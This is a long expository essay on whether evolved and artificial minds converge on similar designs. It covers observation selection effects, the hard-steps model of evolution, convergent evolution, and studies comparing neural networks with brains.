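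This answer covers fairly accurate beliefs about familiar matters, but it doesn't show that people have evolved a general ability to reason by the rules of logic or probability, and their performance suggests that they haven't. Stich reports that 22 of 24 people solved a version of Wason's puzzle with the rule that a sealed envelope needs a 5d stamp. The logic was the same as in the abstract version, so how well people reason depends heavily on what they are reasoning about.

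### One standard, many mechanisms

We need a standard of good reasoning to say that people reason badly, and the usual one for uncertain matters is probability theory. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Stich describes, people who read a personality profile judged it more likely that the person was a Republican lawyer than that he was a lawyer. This can't be right, because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. Someone who bet on such judgements could lose money whatever happened. Suppose he pays 30p for a bet that returns £1 if the man is a Republican lawyer, and sells for 20p a bet that pays £1 if the man is a lawyer. He starts 10p down, and whenever he wins £1 on the first bet, he must pay out £1 on the second.

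This argument does not assume that the reasoner is human, so probability theory has some claim to be a standard for any mind that acts under uncertainty. Stich doubts that there is a single standard, and judges ways of reasoning by how well they achieve what the reasoner values. But even if probability theory is that standard, it determines which answers are right, not how a mind should reach them.

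Suppose 10% of the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, and that 80% of the poisonous ones and 20% of the others have red caps. Out of every 100 mushrooms, 8 are red and poisonous and 18 are red and harmless, so the chance that a red one is poisonous is 8/26, or about 31%. One forager might do this calculation. Another might keep a running tally of red mushrooms and how many made someone ill. A third might recall a few red mushrooms and count how many were poisonous, and a fourth might have a network of neurons whose connections change slightly after each meal until its predictions are about right.

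All four can come close to 31%, so we learn more about the mechanism from their mistakes than from a correct answer. The forager who recalls only five red mushrooms has a 16% chance of recalling no poisonous ones. If the foragers move to a wood where half the mushrooms are poisonous, the right answer becomes 80%. The one who does the calculation can update her answer as soon as she learns this, while the one with the tally has to wait for more people to fall ill. Marcus's catalogue of errors is therefore useful for identifying the mechanism, even if many of the errors turn out to be sensible compromises.

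The defenders of rational analysis mostly accept this distinction. Anderson and Schooler say that their theory of forgetting doesn't commit them to any mechanism of retrieval. The mind could examine memories one at a time, or many at once with more resources going to those more likely to be needed. Lieder and Griffiths don't commit to one computational architecture either, and they discuss models based on random sampling and on explicit rules. Barrett adds that specialised brain mechanisms may each update in line with probability theory, so evidence of such updating doesn't show that a single general-purpose reasoning system produces it.

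Limits on time and energy could narrow the choice of mechanism, since some mechanisms get closer to the standard than others while using the same amount of each. But Lieder and Griffiths accept that if a wide range of mechanisms perform almost equally well, adaptation need not produce the best of them. The mechanism a lineage has could then depend on what its ancestors' brains could already do.

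## What evolved minds can tell us about possible minds

Every evolved mind studied so far comes from Earth, so it is hard to know how easily minds arise or what other forms they could take. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan drew opposite conclusions from Earth's example in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), on whether it is worth searching for radio signals from other civilisations.

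### One success among billions of species

Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species have existed on Earth. Eyes evolved scores of times, but only one species evolved the kind of intelligence that can found a civilisation. Mayr suggested that selection may not favour high intelligence, since millions of species do well without it, or that high intelligence may be extraordinarily difficult to evolve. He cited a suggestion that our ancestors could evolve large brains only after leaving the trees completely, because mothers then had their arms free to carry helpless babies whose brains were still growing.

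Sagan replied that the search is for the "functional equivalent" of humans, meaning any creature that can build a radio telescope. Many evolutionary routes might lead to such a creature, so the total chance could be substantial even if each route is unlikely. He also thought Mayr was inconsistent. If we can generalise from Earth, we should expect a planet with billions of species to produce a technological one well within the lifetime of its star. If we can't, then one technological species in 50 billion on Earth is no guide to other planets.

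Sagan is right that something can be rare among species without being rare among planets. If each species independently had a 1 in 50 billion chance of evolving high intelligence, a planet with 50 billion species would have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. But Sagan's generalisation from Earth has a different flaw, because this debate could only have taken place on a planet where high intelligence evolved.

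### What our own existence can show

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this flaw in detail while assessing the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. The argument assumes that human intelligence wasn't exceptionally hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that most planets with life evolve human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only 1 in 10^1000 do. On either hypothesis, anyone who asks the question will find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Philosophers call this problem, which Powell also had to answer, an *observation selection effect*.

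Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In one thought experiment, a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random member of all observers who exist. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that her existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before she checks her room number, she should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Her room number then favours heads by the same factor, which leaves the two equally likely.

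If we use self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Adding self-indication makes our existence favour the easy hypothesis by a factor of up to 10^1000, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom point out that self-indication has other strange results. For example, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that it does. That is a good reason to find out what we can learn from the biological evidence without assuming self-indication.

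*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes an objection to the whole approach, which Whitmire raised against a similar argument about the origin of life. He thinks we should judge evidence by how likely it was before it occurred, even if we already know that it did. Earth was more likely to produce life if life starts easily, so on this view the existence of life here is evidence that it does. Whether the objection works depends largely on how we describe the evidence. If life starts easily, it was more likely to arise on *this* planet, but with enough planets, it was bound to arise on some planet either way.

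### What separate origins add

Powell answers that separate origins of intelligence are informative even though our own isn't. This also holds under the self-sampling assumption because, as Shulman and Bostrom explain, our existence didn't require evolution to produce intelligence in octopuses or crows.

This evidence could be very strong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lineage reaches octopus-level cognition with probability 0.5 if such cognition is easy to evolve and 0.01 if it is hard. Two lineages besides our own have reached it. If they did so independently, the probability that both would is 0.5² = 0.25 on the easy hypothesis and 0.01² = 0.0001 on the hard one, so the two cases together favour the easy hypothesis by 2,500 to 1.

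But shared inheritance weakens this evidence. Imagine that the hard part was some rare feature of the common ancestor, which only 2% of such ancestors would have had. With it, each descendant lineage has a 0.5 chance of success, and without it none. A lineage's overall chance is still 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, but a single piece of luck now helps both lineages. If human intelligence needed that feature as well, our existence guarantees that the ancestor had it, and the evidence disappears:

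| What makes octopus-level cognition hard to evolve | Chance that both lineages succeed | Ratio favouring the easy hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Each lineage needs its own luck | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 2,500 to 1 |
| The common ancestor needed a rare feature, but humans could have evolved without it | 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 | 50 to 1 |
| The common ancestor needed a rare feature, and so did humans | 1 × 0.5² = 0.25 | 1 to 1 |

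Even a modest suspicion of shared luck greatly reduces the ratio. If we assign, conditional on the hard hypothesis, a 10% probability to the form in the last row and 90% to the form in the first, the ratio falls from 2,500 to about 10. Slides by Shulman list the possibility that the common ancestor's brain happened to be easy to extend, along with the possibilities that human-level intelligence is easy to evolve and that the hard part came after the level of chimps, crows and octopuses.

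The calculation also ignores the lineages that failed. If ten other lineages had a fair opportunity and only two succeeded, the eight failures reduce the ratio from 2,500 to about 11, even if every lineage needed its own luck. With twelve failures, the evidence would slightly favour the hard hypothesis. Two successes in ten or fourteen also fit a probability between 0.5 and 0.01 better than either of those values. It is hard to decide which lineages to count, since a clam or a tapeworm probably never had much use for a large brain.

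None of these cases reached human-level intelligence, so they can't show how hard the last stage was. But the lack of a second human-level species isn't strong evidence that that stage was hard. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, so the first such species may usually prevent others from evolving.

### Easy to evolve doesn't mean only one design

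The update concerns how easily a level of cognition evolves, not how many architectures can achieve it. The chance of success would be 0.5 if there were one good architecture that lineages found half the time, or if there were ten and lineages found each of them 5% of the time. Two further successes are equally likely in both cases, so they can't help us choose between them.

Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, distinguish three ways an innovation might arise, which comparing mechanisms could help tell apart. On a *critical path*, the innovation follows reliably once certain conditions are in place, so lineages that evolve it separately will probably do so in similar ways. With *many paths*, numerous combinations of chance events can produce the same function, so it also evolves reliably, but usually by different mechanisms. In a *random walk*, it depends on something so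 improbable that it is unlikely to happen twice.

If this is right, minds may evolve easily partly because they can work in many different ways. Sagan's many routes to a radio telescope would then support the view that intelligence is common, but count against a privileged architecture. Brains seem to show both patterns. Fan-out, fan-in learning circuits look more like the result of a critical path, whereas birds and mammals use different kinds of neuron in their sensory circuits, which looks more like the result of many paths.

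An architecture that works well at one level may also be hard to extend. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat every human but use methods that don't carry over to most other problems. If octopus brains can't be scaled up to human-level intelligence, several architectures could support an octopus's way of life while only one could support ours.

### Carter's hard steps

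The dates of major events in evolution provide a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He assumed that the processes that set the pace of evolution are unrelated to those that age a star, so there was no reason to expect the two timescales to be similar. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive isotopes to illustrate how unusual such a match is. Of about 3,000 isotopes, only 38 (1.3%) have a half-life within a factor of ten of Earth's orbital period.

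Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars age, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the match is a coincidence. He preferred the third, that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star lasts and evolves only on a few lucky planets. On those planets it has to evolve before the star dies, so a late arrival is no surprise. Carter suggested that evolution had to get through one or two *hard steps*, each of which would typically take longer than the time available. His candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brains of our ancestors.

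When a series of hard steps is completed within a time limit, the time each step took is no guide to its difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which a person has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time. This is because even a lock that takes 100 hours on average is almost equally likely to open in any minute of the hour.

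For the same reason, hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced on planets where they all happen. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of step *m* out of *n* as

*m* × *t*/(*n* + 1)

where *t* is how long the planet stays habitable. With one step and ten billion years, the step should come after five billion, which is close to the 4.5 billion that Earth took. But later research suggests that the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about another billion years, for a total of perhaps 5.6 billion. Five steps would then put the last one at 5/6 × 5.6, or about 4.7 billion years. Carter himself later raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

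The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells (the complex cells of animals and plants), animals with many cells, and humans. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) analysed the dates of such transitions and concluded that the expected time for them to occur probably exceeds Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

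The model also limits how much extreme luck recent human evolution could have involved. If the arrival of humans was the last of five hard steps, the chance that any of the other four fell within the past six million years is about 0.5%. So the 30 or 40 adaptations that Powell thinks contributed to human culture can't nearly all be hard steps in Carter's sense, though each could still have been moderately unlikely.

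### Were the steps really hard?

Supporters of the hard-steps model usually argue that a step was improbable because it happened only once. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, give several other explanations. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may have outcompeted later ones, or changed the planet so much that no other lineage could follow, as when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life began.

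Biologists long believed, for example, that eukaryotes had acquired their light-capturing structures directly from free-living bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they discovered that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing separately, within the past 140 million years. Only three such species are known. If they had gone extinct a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

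Mills and colleagues also have a different explanation for our late arrival. People can't live permanently where there is less than roughly 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only the last 9% or so of Earth's history. A slow rise in oxygen is a good reason for intelligence to have been greatly delayed, and Carter had found it hard to think of any. Mills and colleagues seem to have shown that the coincidence Carter noticed is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than he thought, though they don't claim to have disproved the model.

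Watson defends a version of the model with fewer hard steps. Atmospheric oxygen comes from a kind of photosynthesis that only one group of bacteria evolved, so if its evolution was a lucky event, the conditions humans needed depended on luck too. He accepts that a biological change can take hundreds of millions of years to transform the planet, and when he adds these delays to the model, only two or three hard steps remain. Observations of other planets could help settle the dispute. Watson predicts that astronomers probably won't find atmospheres like modern Earth's, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

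Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the real obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to Carter's original pair. Each code is useless without an interpreter, which the code also helps to specify. Genes, for example, contain the instructions for the machinery that reads genes. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to a working code and interpreter. They may be right, but a crude code with an unreliable interpreter might be useful enough for selection to improve both gradually.

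This debate is mostly about whether intelligence evolves, but one version of it bears directly on path dependence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some early nervous systems might be impossible to develop into highly capable minds. Suppose that this is true of the first nervous system to evolve on 99 planets out of 100, and that animals with it fill the available niches before a better kind can evolve. Observers will appear only on the remaining planet. They will find that nervous systems there have become more complex in many lineages, and may conclude that history made little difference. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* raises a similar possibility for the genetic code, where alternatives that were easier to form may have led to slower evolution or less complex life.

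We have no evidence that this happened to nervous systems, but we wouldn't expect to see any even if it had. Convergence among Earth's animals therefore can't rule out that their shared starting point was unusually fortunate.

### Basins of convergence

To predict what would evolve from other starting points, we need to know what each convergence depends on. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) describes convergence as selection pressures moving lineages from a *basin* to an *attractor*. For sharks and dolphins, the basin is hunting fish at speed, the attractor is a streamlined body, and the pressures come from the physics of water and the need to save energy.

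A lineage has to enter the basin before these pressures apply. Sharks and dolphins are both vertebrates, and invertebrates in the same waters don't evolve that shape. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that every convergence is contingent on something. The outcome may be highly predictable within the basin, but whether a lineage gets there can depend on its history. If 95% of the lineages in a basin evolve some trait but only 10% of lineages ever enter, then 9.5% of all lineages will evolve the trait by this route, though someone who studied only the lineages inside would think it almost inevitable.

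A widespread trait isn't necessarily an attractor. Many animals have hooves, but Kulveit and Hadshar treat this as a case of homology, meaning that the animals inherited hooves from a common ancestor. The number of hooved animals therefore shows only that hooves are viable.

A claim that all capable minds share some property should therefore state the conditions that would lead them to share it. For example, the lineages that evolved fan-out, fan-in learning circuits all had neurons that signal across synapses, limited energy, and a need to learn within a single lifetime. The evidence supports a claim about minds in those conditions. To extend that claim to a mind without neurons, or one with plentiful energy, we would need a reason to think the missing conditions don't matter.

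Kulveit and Hadshar are interested in this because researchers on artificial intelligence often assume that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to pursue consistent goals. Animals provide only limited support for this assumption. Many behave as though they have goals, but to predict what they will do, we usually also need to know their instincts, habits and limitations. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that behaving more consistently takes more information processing, and that the benefit is often too small to justify it. If so, consistent goals might be an attractor only where processing takes few resources or mistakes are very harmful.

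Apes, crows, elephants and dolphins are all intelligent and live in groups, so one hypothesis is that intelligence evolves when an animal's most important problem is predicting other clever animals. In a fixed environment, a bigger brain brings diminishing returns, but when rivals are also getting cleverer, the benefit of more intelligence keeps rising. Octopuses are a difficulty for this hypothesis because they are intelligent but mostly live alone. There may be more than one evolutionary route to intelligence, or the social route may lead to a particular kind of intelligence.

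### A large toolbox or one kind of intelligence?

How much capable minds would differ from one another also depends on what makes a mind *general*, or able to handle a wide range of tasks. Hanson has suggested that the human brain may be general because it has a very large collection of mental tools and some fairly simple ways of searching for useful combinations of them, rather than because of any single secret.

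Hanson's model is the chemistry of single-celled organisms. Many of them make far more kinds of enzyme than they need in any one environment, which takes extra resources but lets them live in many environments. The surplus also makes them easier to improve by random changes, because many different sets of enzymes can do the same job, as in a neutral network. A skeleton has no spare bones, and he thinks skeletons adapt more slowly as a result.

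In a brain, the search for good combinations could happen over evolutionary time, during an individual's life, and eventually through culture. Hanson thinks this would explain why people use less of their brains for a task as they get better at it, and why some people manage well after losing half of their brain. These facts give his view some support, but a single general learning method spread across the whole brain could also explain them.

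If Hanson is right, capable minds might converge on having many mental tools, with history largely determining which ones. Two such minds could be equally general and still find different tasks easy.

The essay *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* suggests the opposite, that all intelligence is fundamentally of one kind. It proposes that any system with enough computing power will develop the same general features, whatever it is made of and wherever it came from. People can often understand and predict what crows and octopuses do, and chatbots don't seem very alien either. The essay argues that if the range of possible intelligences were vast, it would be surprising for evolution and engineering to arrive at such similar ones.

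This argument has several problems. The essay concedes that chatbots learn from human writing and human feedback, so their resemblance to us is not an independent case. Crows and octopuses share ancestors with us, and we may notice their intelligence mainly when it resembles ours. Computing power alone can't be sufficient, since a warehouse of computers that only processes payrolls has plenty of it and shows no sign of becoming intelligent. At the very least, something has to select or train a system to solve varied problems before it can enter the basin.

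Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above some threshold are similar, and all general intelligence is in that sense of one kind. This would count against a privileged architecture, because very different designs could eventually do the same things, though they would still differ in how much time and energy they needed for each task.

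The two suggestions also imply different outcomes as minds become more capable. If all intelligence is of one kind, differences in what minds find easy should shrink as their computing power grows. If generality comes from a toolbox, a mind could gain much more computing power and still be bad at something another mind finds easy, because its history never supplied the right tool.

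## Do artificial networks reach the same solutions as brains?

Artificial neural networks are another example of cognition, one that didn't descend from Earth's first nervous systems. In *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, Solé and Seoane (2022) use them to ask whether nature has already found every good cognitive design.

An artificial network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's version from the 1940s, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. A unit with two inputs of weight 1 switches on only when both inputs are on if its threshold is 1.5, but needs only one if its threshold is 0.5. Combinations of such units can carry out any logical operation. Most modern networks learn their weights by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly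 in the direction that reduces the network's errors.

Brains and machines resemble each other partly because engineers copied brains. McCulloch and Pitts based their unit on what biologists then knew about neurons, so it isn't a case of convergence. Wiring is a better candidate. In both brains and computer chips, the number of connections *C* between a block of *N* components and everything outside it roughly follows Rent's rule:

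*C* = *kN*^*p*

where *k* is the average number of connections per component and *p* lies between 0 and 1. If *k* is 4 and *p* is 0.75, a block of 16 components has 32 outside connections and a block of 256 has 256, so sixteen times the components need only eight times the connections. Chip designers have to pack wiring into a small space, as brains do, and that is probably enough to explain the match.

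### Empty regions in the space of minds

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) look for designs that evolution may have missed. They place natural, artificial and hybrid systems in three spaces, each with three dimensions, and try to explain why large parts of each space are empty.

| What the space contains | Dimensions | Empty region | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly systems without neurons, such as cells, slime moulds and laboratory-grown tissues | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Many combinations of the three | History, energy and ecology confine evolution to a few viable designs, and laboratories can build only some kinds of system |
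| Animals with nervous systems, robots and software | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity | Artificial systems with high agency | Engineers build machines whose survival doesn't depend on what they do |
| Pairs of a person and an AI system | The AI's complexity, human control through feedback, depth of exchange | Rich conversation with a complex AI, until language models arrived | Nobody had built a suitable AI |

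Agency here means how much a system's choices affect its chances of continuing to exist. If an animal has a 90% chance of surviving the month when it chooses well and a 20% chance when it acts at random, its choices make a difference of 70 percentage points. A chess program's choices make no difference, because its owner can restore it from a copy however badly it plays. The gap in agency between animals and machines is therefore real, but it reflects how machines persist, and we can infer little from it about how they reason.

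The positions in these spaces are also matters of judgement. Solé and colleagues say that the distances have no exact meaning, so nobody can measure how large an empty region is. It is also unclear why a region is empty, since a historical accident, a physical limit and a lack of engineering skill would all leave the same gap. Building a system that fills the gap rules out a physical limit, as happened with language models in the third space, but until then the region is only a place to look for alternative minds. Solé and colleagues hope that hybrids, such as robots controlled by living neurons in a dish, will fill other gaps.

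### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. A network's representation of a picture or sentence is the pattern of activity that the picture or sentence produces in the network's units.

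Two networks have different units, so researchers compare which items each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

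The overlap was still small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.5% for one pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance alone would give about 1%.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items. One of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also seemed to show convergence, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can score higher by chance. Adding units to each layer raises the score even for unrelated networks. Adding layers raises it too, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a misleadingly high score, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

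To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how high the best score could get by chance. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

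Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the agreement on neighbours reflects much similarity between the models. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because no other item is closer. In a large one, the vision model might match it with a car in the same pose, and the language model with a car of the same make. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The upward trend also didn't continue with newer language models when the researchers measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

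Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, find weaknesses in both criticisms. Correcting for the best match between layers can remove a trend that may be real. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85, yet the upward trend remained when they compared fixed layers. The ten nearest neighbours are also closer together in a bigger collection, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. Shi and colleagues therefore regard convergence on the whole arrangement as an open question.

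However, the stricter test can't be the only reason for the drop, because pairs of models that had learned from the same kind of data kept an overlap of 35% to 62% on the same large collections. Vision and language models probably agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently, which is roughly what Barton and Barrett would expect of minds with different senses.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe the result. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation.

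### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that succeed are more likely to be alike. They call this the *contravariance principle*, and it may explain why artificial networks and brains converge.

Curve-fitting illustrates how a harder task can have fewer solutions. A cubic curve, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³, has four adjustable numbers. Infinitely many such curves pass through two given points, but only one passes through four points with different values of *x*. With ten adjustable numbers instead of four, infinitely many curves would pass through the same four points. A hard task therefore narrows the choice of solutions much less if a system has spare capacity.

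The main evidence comes from vision. Researchers trained networks to recognise objects in photographs, without using brain recordings, and found that the networks' activity predicted how neurons in monkeys' visual areas would respond to new pictures. Untrained networks predicted the responses less well, and so did layers that corresponded to the wrong brain area. Cao and Yamins think this would be a remarkable coincidence if the task didn't force both systems towards similar solutions.

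If animals share a design only because their ancestors happened to evolve it, there would be no particular reason for a network trained from scratch to develop it too. A match between networks and brains is therefore evidence against that explanation, provided that the network's designers didn't copy the design from brains.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized part of the argument in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two networks in which a weighted sum of one network's final-layer units can reproduce each final-layer unit of the other. If both networks are *minimal*, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates the work of others, the units in their earlier layers must match one to one, except in extremely rare cases. A hard task matters because it forces a network to use more of its units.

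Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, but they leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal. They suggest that evolution would favour minimal brains because they use less energy, while Barron and colleagues emphasise the advantages of overlapping pathways, a form of redundancy. The theorem also applies to networks made from the same kind of unit, so it doesn't show that very different architectures would converge.

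Experiments with recurrent networks, whose signals travel in loops, suggest that whether networks reach the same solution depends on the level at which they are compared. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Ann Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made separately trained networks more similar in their activity over time but less similar in their weights. In the terms used for brains, harder tasks led the networks toward something like a shared algorithm, but with more varied circuits.

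Simple tasks can also be solved by different algorithms. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes a two-neuron network that could solve a task in several ways, depending on its initial connections. The usual training method may also hide alternatives. For *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers penalised new networks for activity that could be predicted from previously trained networks. The new networks still learned the tasks, but they held information in changing patterns of activity, whereas standard networks tended to hold it in steady ones. Some of the new networks also did better under difficult, unfamiliar conditions.

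This is good evidence that several algorithms can solve those tasks, and that networks can resemble one another because they share a training method. But these were standard neuroscience tasks, much simpler than most of what a brain does.

### One image, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image. Each unit's activity can also be drawn as an image, which lets us see how the network builds the picture.

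The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program made mutated copies of the networks that generated them. The process had no fixed goal, and visitors often changed direction when something interesting appeared. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the first network, which generates an image of a skull, into layers without changing its computation. They then gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

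The two images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. A network can draw both eyes with one rule based on distance from the midline, or it can learn each eye separately. The bred network represents the skull's symmetry in its early layers and has separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the earlier layers contain apparently unrelated patterns, and symmetry appears only in the final layer.

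The difference affects how the networks respond to changes. Altering single weights in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink while leaving it recognisable. In the trained network, such changes just distorted the picture. Two more Picbreeder images gave similar results. So two designs can perform equally well but differ greatly in evolvability, as the proteins BCL-2 and MCL-1 did.

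This doesn't conflict with Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, because the trained network used far more distinct patterns than the task needed and so was probably not minimal. It is also a less clear case of path dependence than it first appears, because the networks faced different selection as well as taking different paths. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favours networks whose mutations produce varied images that people find compelling, while gradient descent rewards only performance. Training a network by gradient descent on each of the skull's ancestors in turn would help to separate the effect of the path from the effect of selection.

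Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same kind of disorganisation. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had no single procedure for addition. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, which could mean that they are better organised internally or that their disorganisation is harder to detect.

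### The hardware lottery

History also affects which designs engineers develop. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term *hardware lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out the important methods decades before the networks became practical. The networks became practical only when researchers began running them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games but which turned out to be very good at the arithmetic that neural networks need.

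Suppose one design learns twice as much as another from each calculation, but existing chips run the other design's calculations ten times as fast. The less efficient design will learn five times as much per hour. If it becomes popular, manufacturers will make chips that suit it even better, and its lead will grow. This resembles the Pólya urn, where each draw makes the same colour more likely next time.

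Hooker's argument is a reason not to assume that the dominant design is the best one, but it doesn't show that a better design exists. Engineers can also switch designs more easily than evolution can, because they can build a new system from scratch while the old one stays in use.

### Mathematics without a brain's anatomy

In 2026 AI models solved major open problems in mathematics. Yamins and Nayebi describe a smaller case, their own theorem. They had long suspected it was true, but the key steps became clear only when they worked on it with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro. The model found the right definition of minimality for one class of networks and suggested the proof of an important lemma. Yamins and Nayebi verified all the final proofs and call the model's ideas "remarkably creative and incisive".

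Companies publish little about how their strongest models work. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, OpenAI described it as transformer-style but withheld its size and other details of its architecture. A transformer is a network in which each word or symbol can draw directly on information from others in the text, through a process called attention. Transformers have no cortex, thalamus or cerebellum, and they run on digital chips.

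A brain's anatomy is therefore not required for advanced mathematical reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of birds and monkeys, because the physical difference is much greater and the task is among the hardest that humans attempt. But this evidence is only about the circuit, and the model could still use some of the same algorithms as mathematicians. Yamins and Nayebi consider it an open question how transformers relate to the brain.

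### Why artificial networks are not independent samples

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including a great deal of mathematics. If they reason as we do, they may have picked up our methods from that text. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, often with labels that people chose. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect broad agreement between vision and language models.

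The designs also have a shared history. Cao and Yamins point out that the networks that best predict activity in the visual brain came from engineers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and mostly knew little neuroscience. But they used designs inspired by people who had drawn on neuroscience decades earlier. For example, engineers chose early on to process an image in a series of stages, and later networks kept that design.

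Suppose a capable network has a 90% chance of resembling a brain if only one design works well, and a 10% chance if many designs work and the network has an independent origin. A resemblance then favours the single design by 9 to 1. If borrowed ideas and human data raise the 10% to 60%, a resemblance favours it by only 1.5 to 1. A lack of resemblance would then be stronger evidence, favouring many designs by 40% to 10%, or 4 to 1.

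Some similarities between artificial networks and brains are more independent than others. Networks trained on photographs develop units in their early layers that respond to edges at particular angles, like neurons in the visual cortex, although nobody programs them to. Solé and Seoane cite work by Greg Stephens and colleagues, who found from the statistics of natural images that edge detectors pick out the simplest and most noticeable features. That is a reason for any system that learns from such images to develop edge detectors, whatever its history. Nobody has a comparable explanation for how a whole mind should organise memory, planning and control.

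A more independent sample would have to learn without human data and use a design not influenced by neuroscience. Digital organisms come closer to this than language models do, but they are far too simple to compare with a whole brain.
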